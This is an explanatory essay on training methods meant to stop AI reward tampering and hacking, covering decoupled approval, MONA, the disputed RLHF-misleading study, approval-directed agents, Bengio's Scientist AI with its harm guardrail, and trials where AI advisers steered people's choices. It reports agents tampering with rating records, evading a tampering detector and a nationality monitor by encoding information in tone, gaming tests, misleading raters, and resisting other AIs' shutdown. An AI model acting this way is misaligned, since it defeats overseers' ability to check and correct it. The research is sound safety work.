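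In the model, the agent is in state s, takes action a, and asks for approval of a query k, which is also an action. The person's true rating is δ(s, k). The action a leads to a new state s′, and the agent observes δ(s, k) + c, where c is an offset that depends on s′. An ordinary learner always asks about the action it has just taken, so k = a, and training pushes it toward actions that maximise the true rating plus the offset.

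Suppose adding the index has a true rating of 1. A second action, editing the program that records ratings so that it adds 10 to the next rating, has a true rating of 0. The ordinary learner observes a rating of 1 for adding the index and 10 for the edit, so it learns to make the edit.

Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy, the probabilities with which it picks each action. The agent takes one and learns only from the rating of the other, called the query. If the agent edits the program half the time, the tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating of either query. A query about the index then gets an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6, and a query about the edit gets 0 + 5 = 5. Because the index still rates 1 higher, training makes the edit rarer.

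The general proof is short. With π(k | s) as the probability of choosing k in state s, and d as the observed rating, each update is

new parameters = old parameters + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α sets the size of the step. Since the action and the query are independent, the offset contributes its average multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is always zero. Tampering therefore adds noise to training without favouring any action.

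Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it to a slower procedure, in which the agent waits for the supervisor to score an action before taking it. The procedure closely resembles a permission prompt, with a score in place of a yes or no. Because the score comes before the action, the action can't corrupt it. Decoupling gives similar protection without making the agent wait.

They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and move. The approval came from a network that was trained beforehand on the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true ratings ever differed by more than 10.

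| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

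Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard families of learning algorithm. The last row gives the rate for an agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often accidents happen. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. Those agents learned only from the rating of the current step, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they threw them around when they came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed much of the remaining block-moving.

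The detector caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent. But the agent trained against it learned to evade it by shifting both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof covers only tampering that shifts every rating by the same amount. An agent that persuades its overseer that deletions are harmless raises the ratings of deletions only, and decoupling does not prevent this. The theory also assumes that the overseer's ratings are accurate.

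### Removing credit from later steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, addresses reward hacking that takes several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own, as when an agent first weakens a test and then passes it.

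Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action aᵢ at step i to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j,

where E is an average over what may happen and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The sum lets credit from a later success flow back to the step that prepared it. MONA drops the sum and maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. (The immediate reward may still be a measured result. Consequence-invariant training is stricter, since the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence which model is selected.)

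Suppose a database agent first writes a speed test, then makes a change and earns a reward if the change passes the test. It can write a broad test with a thousand varied searches or a narrow one that repeats a single customer's search. The numbers in this example are invented, and γ = 1.

| Test written at step 1 | Step 1 reward, including the forecast | Best reward available at step 2 | Total |
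|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.7, by adding the index | 1.2 |
| Narrow | 0.4 | 1.0, by storing that one customer's answer | 1.4 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and learns to write the narrow test, which leaves nearly every customer still waiting eight seconds. MONA compares 0.5 with 0.4, learns to write the broad test, and at step 2 learns to add the index for 0.7. The engineer only had to find the broad test a little more useful, even if she never noticed the trick with the stored answer.

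MONA would learn the narrow test too if she rated it 0.6 because it looked tidier. It would also learn the narrow test if, instead of forecasting, she ran step 2 with each test and rated step 1 by the resulting score.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, at each step, a MONA agent can gain by controlling the current state, its immediate reward and its current approval, but not by controlling any later state or reward. It can therefore still gain by influencing the rater within the step. They also showed that the method need not limit the agent to the overseer's level of performance. In theory, the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the forecast equals the value the expert would go on to achieve from that point, and it is optimal if the forecasts are perfect.

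### Three settings

In the coding task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary training the agent learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both agents had exactly the same rewards. (To leave room for improvement, the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.)

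In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent given ordinary training scored higher because it had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities did not change its decisions.

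In one of these runs, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, suggests that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so hiding the information was easier to learn. If so, a developer could end up with concealed reasoning without ever training against a monitor.

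The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for double reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one. When the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, that agent unlearned the trick, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

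### What MONA costs

MONA gives up some measured reward almost by definition, and some of that reward may be valuable. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In the grid, when forecasts were noisier, the agent had to optimise over more steps to solve the task at all, and optimising over more steps made the camera trick more likely. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could still usually detect and patch.

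The size of a step also affects safety, because MONA does not prevent a hack that happens within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could still cheat at the second step by listing the expected answers in its program. The designer should make each step small enough for a person to evaluate accurately, so approving a long plan as a single step is risky.

Approval must also be based on predicted results rather than observed ones. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led that copy to use nationality, so the hack returned. The researchers rank six ways of producing approval, from an overseer who imagines finishing the task herself to one who watches the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a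 prediction market is risky, because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without revealing how the agent would get it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the grid to test what happens when approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect formula. He reports that systems cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA, but both figures come from data files that the original team released, so they are not independent evidence. Heath also re-ran a simpler version of the experiment.

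In Heath's new experiments with learned approval, the agent never cheated in the best run, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% under perfect approval. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is very weak evidence that the method is safe. Real overseers are learned or human, and we don't yet know whether the method is safe with them in this setting.

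### Learning to look good

With all these methods, as with any training on ratings, a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw can score well. MONA's theorem does not rule out the incentive to produce such plans. The MONA team describes its method as pretty similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on ratings of single responses.

For a while, the standard evidence of the problem was an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models, of about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a general reward model, trained on chatbot users' preferences, or one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. Another model wrote programs and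 was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people check code.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and up to three minutes per answer. The students could run the code and had up to ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
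|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, on questions where guessing gets 50%. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program fooled its judge despite passing only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and was recognized as incorrect.

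*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The training program cut each passage off so early that some 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to be right and isn't penalised for being wrong, so it can improve only by sounding right. In a re-run of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

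Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, the opposite of the original result. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompting was enough to remove the original pattern. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment.

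The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They still say the deception was unintended.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. The 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text, and its figures don't show how much RLHF usually misleads people. But the situation described in the original team's defence does occur. A rater who can't check a plan for a new drug is much like a reward model without the passage, and training on that rater's approval would favour persuasive plans over sound ones. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute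 the general risk, and they note that companies optimising for their own users' reactions have already encountered it.

### Searching for whatever the grader likes

A related dispute concerns agents that choose by searching for the option with the highest predicted rating. In 2018 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, set out an analogy that many later discussions use. An agent that maximises the number its scoring program will produce may rewrite the program to produce a bigger number. If the agent instead scores each plan with its current program, the plan "rewrite the program" gets a low score, because rewriting achieves nothing that the current program rewards.

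The same approach works for a human judge. An agent that maximises the engineer's future approval may delete the records and send her a misleading report. An approval-directed agent is supposed to go by what she would say now if she heard the whole plan, and she would object to the misleading report.

Critics reply that the agent is still optimising against a grader, and the grader makes mistakes. It doesn't have to manipulate the engineer tomorrow if some plan already exists that she would wrongly rate at 0.99 today, and the more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find one. (The same selection effect arises when a system generates many proposals and shows a person only the best-scoring few.)

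Christiano had anticipated that an agent which simply maximises predicted approval might find and take actions the overseer misunderstands. He argued that if her approval also governs the agent's internal steps, it won't search for such actions, because she would not approve of the search. This is a good answer if someone can tell what the internal steps are. In the loan task, the agent's text was fully visible but revealed nothing to the monitor.

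Richard Ngo raised a different doubt in 2020. Training that rewards only the current step may still produce a model that has learned to plan ahead and pursue its own aims. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, although MONA removes a training incentive for multi-step hacks, a model could still carry one out because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training.

### Byrnes's case from human pride

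In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, tried to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from the newer idea of iterated amplification. He has never believed that amplification would produce very powerful AI, but he thinks approval-directed agents may still be viable without it.

He starts from two problems that he credits to Demski. The first is that no person can inspect every plan such a system considers. Even a human considers several plans a second, so a capable AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A model trained to imitate the supervisor would have to make them, and its judgments may differ from the supervisor's. The second is that the supervisor may not know enough to judge a plan. If the AI is inventing a new technology and must decide whether to explore some exotic physical effect, an imitation of today's supervisor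 can't evaluate the choice, because the supervisor has never heard of the effect.

Byrnes suggests that some people already work this way. A man might be proud of being honest, largely because someone he admires values honesty. He would love that person's approval and could perhaps get it by faking honesty. But when he considers faking it, he imagines how that person would react, feels ashamed and drops the idea. The imagined person judges the plan before he acts on it, as Demski's scheme requires. Byrnes attributes the shame to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's inborn reward system. If he is right, evaluation by an imagined judge is at least compatible with general intelligence, and engineers might learn from the mechanism.

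Byrnes says he has no plan for building such an AI and doesn't know whether the two problems can be solved. He also admits that the proud man sometimes cheats anyway.

One commenter asked whether humans show that the competence problem is solvable. The commenter said the most gifted people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and seldom into philosophy or long-range strategy, perhaps because they feel the same limit. The commenter also suspected that people behave tolerably well partly because their intelligence is limited, and that a developer could remove that limit from an AI. Byrnes answered that his claim was narrower. The figure a person admires may be long dead or a cartoon character, and so can't supervise that person's work in physics. He wants to know how a brain produces the behaviour in the few people who show it, regardless of what most people do.

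The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Results could correct it, but rewarding the agent for results brings back the incentives that approval was meant to remove. A partial solution is to have the overseer, rather than the agent, learn from results. An engineer who has lost five years of tax records will rate deletion plans differently afterwards, and the agent then learns from her new ratings. This is slow, and it works only for harms that she lives to see and can trace to their cause.

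## Predictors trained to have no stake in what happens

Training on approval still rewards a system for how people react to its outputs. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and neural network pioneer, wants to remove that reward too. LawZero, the Montreal research organisation where he is scientific director, is developing a system it calls the Scientist AI. The system would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

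### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency down into three ingredients, each a matter of degree.

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal.
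- Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

The Scientist AI paper argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. A system that can only propose options lacks many of these affordances. The Scientist AI design keeps the intelligence but goes further by limiting affordances to reporting probabilities and trying to eliminate goals.

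Under their definition, even a simple classifier has a preference if developers train it to count mistakes on one class double, but not if they train it only for accuracy. A language model trained only to predict text isn't goal-directed in this sense either, though training on human ratings usually makes it so. Bengio also worries about text prediction itself, because a model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown, which he found hard to explain as a way of earning reward.

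### Separating a claim from the fact that someone made it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design formally. The design's first stage, contextualisation, labels every record in the training data as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of programs that somebody ran, and proven statements. Nearly everything else is labelled a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time.

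Suppose a consultant's email to the retailer says "the old orders can go". The training data would contain "the consultant wrote on 3 March that the old orders can go", which is true whether or not he was right. Whether he was right is a latent variable, which nobody observed and the model has to infer. For each claim in the data, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it.

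Suppose such claims are true 30% of the time. The consultant would write this one 80% of the time if it were true, and 40% of the time if it were false, because he copies the line from an old template. Bayes' rule then gives

probability that the claim is true = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%.

A hundred more emails copied from the same template would hardly change this, since the template explains them all. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, make the same point about an internet flooded with posts claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start to repeat the claim, while one trained on the contextualised version would learn more about the people who post it.

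The two forms also let a user ask either about an expert's opinion ("Would an expert say that deletion is safe?") or about the database itself ("Is deletion safe?").

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it, which is a large gap. For example, a backup program may log "backup completed" even when the backup file is empty. The line is a program's output, which would make it a factual observation, but it is also a claim about the backup that may be false. The design sensibly treats unclear cases as communication acts by default, but something still has to recognise them across an enormous amount of text.

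### Training towards a single right answer

The Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the dataset of n contextualised records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before the model has any data. The prior favours short explanations. Each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability, so one that needs ten extra bits starts out 1,024 times less likely.

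The training objective J measures the distance between Q and Pₙ, and it reaches zero only when they agree on every question. Each question therefore has one best answer, so a perfectly trained Predictor cannot choose among equally good ones. Such a Predictor can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest, meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of training, and never on the effects of those answers.

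The posterior also averages over explanations instead of picking one. Suppose the evidence supports two readings of the tax rules equally well, and deleting the old orders has a 60% chance of serious harm under one and almost none under the other. An ordinary network may base its estimate on just one reading, but the posterior averages the two and gives about a 30% chance of serious harm.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions like this, so a neural network called Q approximates it. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "a complete backup exists". Q gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements. The system can show these statements to the user as an explanation. Q keeps no memory between questions, which should make it harder for any hidden plan to continue from one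 answer to the next.

### Consequence-invariant training

Under this rule, training must never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids developers from saving several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error after deployment, because that version might have lowered its error by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can add any such consequences they later observe to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

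The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior's probabilities. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν gives the probability that one training step turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ.

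For example, suppose two firms, Red and Blue, are equally likely to win a contract, and swapping their names changes nothing else in the prior. Two predictors are equally accurate, but publishing the first one's answers helps Red. If the objective scores the first predictor higher for that reason, swapping the names reverses the scores, so the objective breaks the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which a number moves one step left or right at random, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. An invariant predictor must be identical to its mirror image, so it cannot drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would drive it towards −5. But it could drive the number towards 0, because mirroring leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore does not rule out a goal that every relabelling leaves unchanged.

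They say that this property is hard to check from a system's answers, and that exactly how the formal definition relates to the rule in words is still an open question. An auditor would probably have to inspect the training code. The definition also covers only one training run. A company that retrained every month and kept the training recipe whose answers its customers liked best would be selecting on consequences, even if each run followed the rule.

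### Withholding an answer above a harm threshold

Code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides which questions to ask it and what to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. People specify a harmful event H, and the scaffold compares its chances if the answer goes out with its chances if the system says nothing. It makes the comparison in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

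logit Q(H | c, release the answer) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing) ≥ α.

Here c is the context and α is a threshold that people set in advance.

In the slow database example, H is the event that the shop permanently loses records it needs. The Predictor doesn't write plans, so another model in the scaffold produces the usual three plans. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for the chance of H if the engineer carries out each one. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance is 1% if the system outputs nothing. A threshold of α = 0.5 blocks any plan that raises the odds of H by about 65% or more.

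| Plan | Chance of H if carried out | Increase in log-odds | Shown to the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 1.1% | 0.10 | Yes |
| Server | 1.3% | 0.27 | Yes |
| Deletion | 30% | 3.75 | No |

The engineer sees the first two plans with their probabilities, chooses one and carries it out herself.

The table covers what happens if she carries out a plan, whereas the formula covers what happens if the system shows it to her. If the Predictor gives only a one-in-fifty chance that she will run the deletion plan, then showing it raises the chance of H from 1% to about 1.6%. The log-odds rise by 0.46, which is below the threshold, so the plan appears on her screen. A guardrail that relies on the reviewer being careful will show her more dangerous plans, so for plans the scaffold should query the Predictor about what happens if she carries them out.

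Small risks can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.4 and their effects add, each stays within the limit for a single answer, but together they raise the chance of H from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They leave to future work how to divide this limit among individual answers. Their formula also treats not answering as safe, which is wrong if the slow website is about to put the shop out of business.

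The guardrail also depends on what people include in H. If H covers only data theft, the deletion plan passes. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by rejecting an action if it would be harmful under any reasonably plausible reading of the safety rules. This helps when the rules are vague, but not when they omit a harm that nobody thought of.

In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) add an intermediate response, in which the system requests further checks or human approval. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. They present the Predictor as one of several safeguards, including access controls and independent monitoring.

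### What the safety bound claims

Real training stops before Q matches the posterior exactly. The remaining errors could, in principle, be just the ones that let a disaster past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. If we sort all the predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands by their score on J, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the bound is 0.1%. If C is instead a million, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

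The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. The case for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 messages that the guardrail should block. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

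Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the errors aren't independent, the number can be very different. Neural networks generalise, so a single false belief, such as "encouraging a user to rely on the chatbot is harmless", could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The share might then be close to 1%. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors are of a kind that the objective barely penalises.

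The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band during testing would show that R is large, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

Readers who doubt the argument about C can rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, Q approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail, which someone still has to establish for each use.

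The theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- misuse by people
- agents built on top of the Predictor
- questions designed to trick it
- several Predictors interacting
- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged

The first exclusion matters most to the engineer. One wrong answer is enough to erase the tax records, so she can take little reassurance from the argument about coordinated errors. She needs the Predictor to be accurate about databases and tax law, and the case for its accuracy depends on assumptions that nobody has tested at scale.

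### Where goals can come back in

Since the Predictor only scores statements, a separate generator has to write the plans. Fornasiere and colleagues accept an untrustworthy generator, even one that produces self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a weak but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison is strongest where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in mathematics. But checking a plan means forecasting its effects, which can be as hard as writing the plan.

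The generator's search can also exploit the guardrail's mistakes, just as an approval-directed agent's search can exploit its overseer's. If the Predictor misses 1% of harmful plans, and its misses are independent, a generator that tries 300 harmful variants has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio acknowledged this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview and compared it to jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to break their rules. He said it can arise when developers train the generator and the guardrail separately. Part of his answer is to have the system estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is and reject questions on which it is unreliable.

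Even without a clever generator, a scaffold can pursue goals by running Karnofsky's loop with the Predictor scoring each action and the last line changed from reporting to acting. The 2025 paper warned that a user could build such an agent on purpose or by accident, and that even asking for action plans might bring back the drive to gain resources and power. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, told Bengio that critics thought the conversion was too easy. Bengio replied that he intends to use it. After the guardrail, his next step is an agentic Scientist AI, which he hopes will have similar guarantees. The project therefore plans to go beyond proposal-only systems, to agents that the 2026 theorem does not cover.

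A goal might also form inside the Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to operate through coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They admit that the network may encode beliefs that never appear in words, so their reply depends partly on the same untested claims about R and C.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

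Suppose the Predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 2%, depositors leave their money where it is, and 2% is correct. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw it, and 90% is correct. Both forecasts satisfy the consistency condition

q = Q(the bank fails | x, release q),

where q is the published probability. Accuracy can't settle which one to publish, but the choice may decide whether the bank survives. Earlier work on oracles dealt with this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The 2025 paper adopts that method, which gives a single forecast, although it describes a world in which the forecast stayed secret.

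The 2026 paper instead has the Predictor work out what would follow from publishing each possible q, without letting the results affect its training. The scaffold then picks among the consistent forecasts using a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest chance of harm. This rule is a goal, but people can see and audit it.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a jam is 50% or more, the true chance might be 10% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one. The scaffold has to publish the least inconsistent number, which is just under 50% here and wrong by about 30 points. Fornasiere and colleagues note that training the Predictor to answer such "what if we published this?" questions accurately is also an unsolved problem.

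### Capability without reinforcement learning

Developers rely on reinforcement learning for much of what makes current agents useful, so a system without it may lose to its competitors. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep all the knowledge in an ordinary text predictor, because its probabilities contain enough information to recover the likely next word. They have not tested this. Even if it is true, it covers only what models learn from text, not the skills they gain later by trial and error.

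Their other answer is to put web searches, experiments and other activity in the scaffold. A learned component could still choose which database to search, but its training would reward it only for improving the prediction. A retailer could also pair the Predictor with an ordinary coding model that writes the plans. That would probably work well enough to be useful, but the retailer would again be relying on a model that might have its own goals, and safety would depend on the guardrail.

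There may also be a loss outside mathematics and science, where most data are claims and few are verified facts. The model might then treat "this strategy will work" as meaning little more than "experts say it will work". Bengio and colleagues expect to avoid this because the model must explain many different sources with the same underlying facts. They suggest testing for the problem by asking the same question in different wordings and languages, and by comparing answers about a claim with answers about who believes it.

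### What LawZero has built so far

The 2025 paper set out a short-term plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails, and a long-term plan to train a Scientist AI from scratch. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor. The one experiment on the page used existing open models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some kinds of disturbance are common in training, so a model might be able to use them to detect that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to safety testing in general, but it doesn't test contextualisation, consequence-invariant training or the harm threshold.

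In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with each component tested at increasing sizes.

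## How the choice and presentation of options steers the decision

Even when a predictor has no goals of its own, the software around it shows some options and leaves others out. Johnson and colleagues pointed out, in discussing the ten-level scale, that filtering the options can matter as much as selecting one.

A system can also list every option and still influence the choice by how it describes them. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after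 consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, one had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established influence tactics.

The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. (Multiplying the odds by 5 would raise a 20% chance to 56%.) The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two advisers helpful.

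### A coin flip behind each piece of advice

Those advisers had bad instructions and promoted options that were plainly worse. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of a milder case, in which the AI was honest and every option was defensible. Most research on reliance counts a mistake when someone accepts wrong advice or overrides right advice. Neither can happen when there is no right answer, so the trial measured only whose preference prevailed. In Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the same researchers wrote that they wanted to check the assumption that the agent writes the code while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

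In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused, were asked to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, in which about 40% of its members had enrolled. Its board was deciding whether to extend the service to everyone or discontinue it. The board would keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. Each analyst worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

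The work involved four analytical decisions and then the recommendation. For each decision and each analyst, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to adopt that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

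Participants matched the agent's assigned side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. The rates for each decision come from a Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
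| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels and adjust for differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

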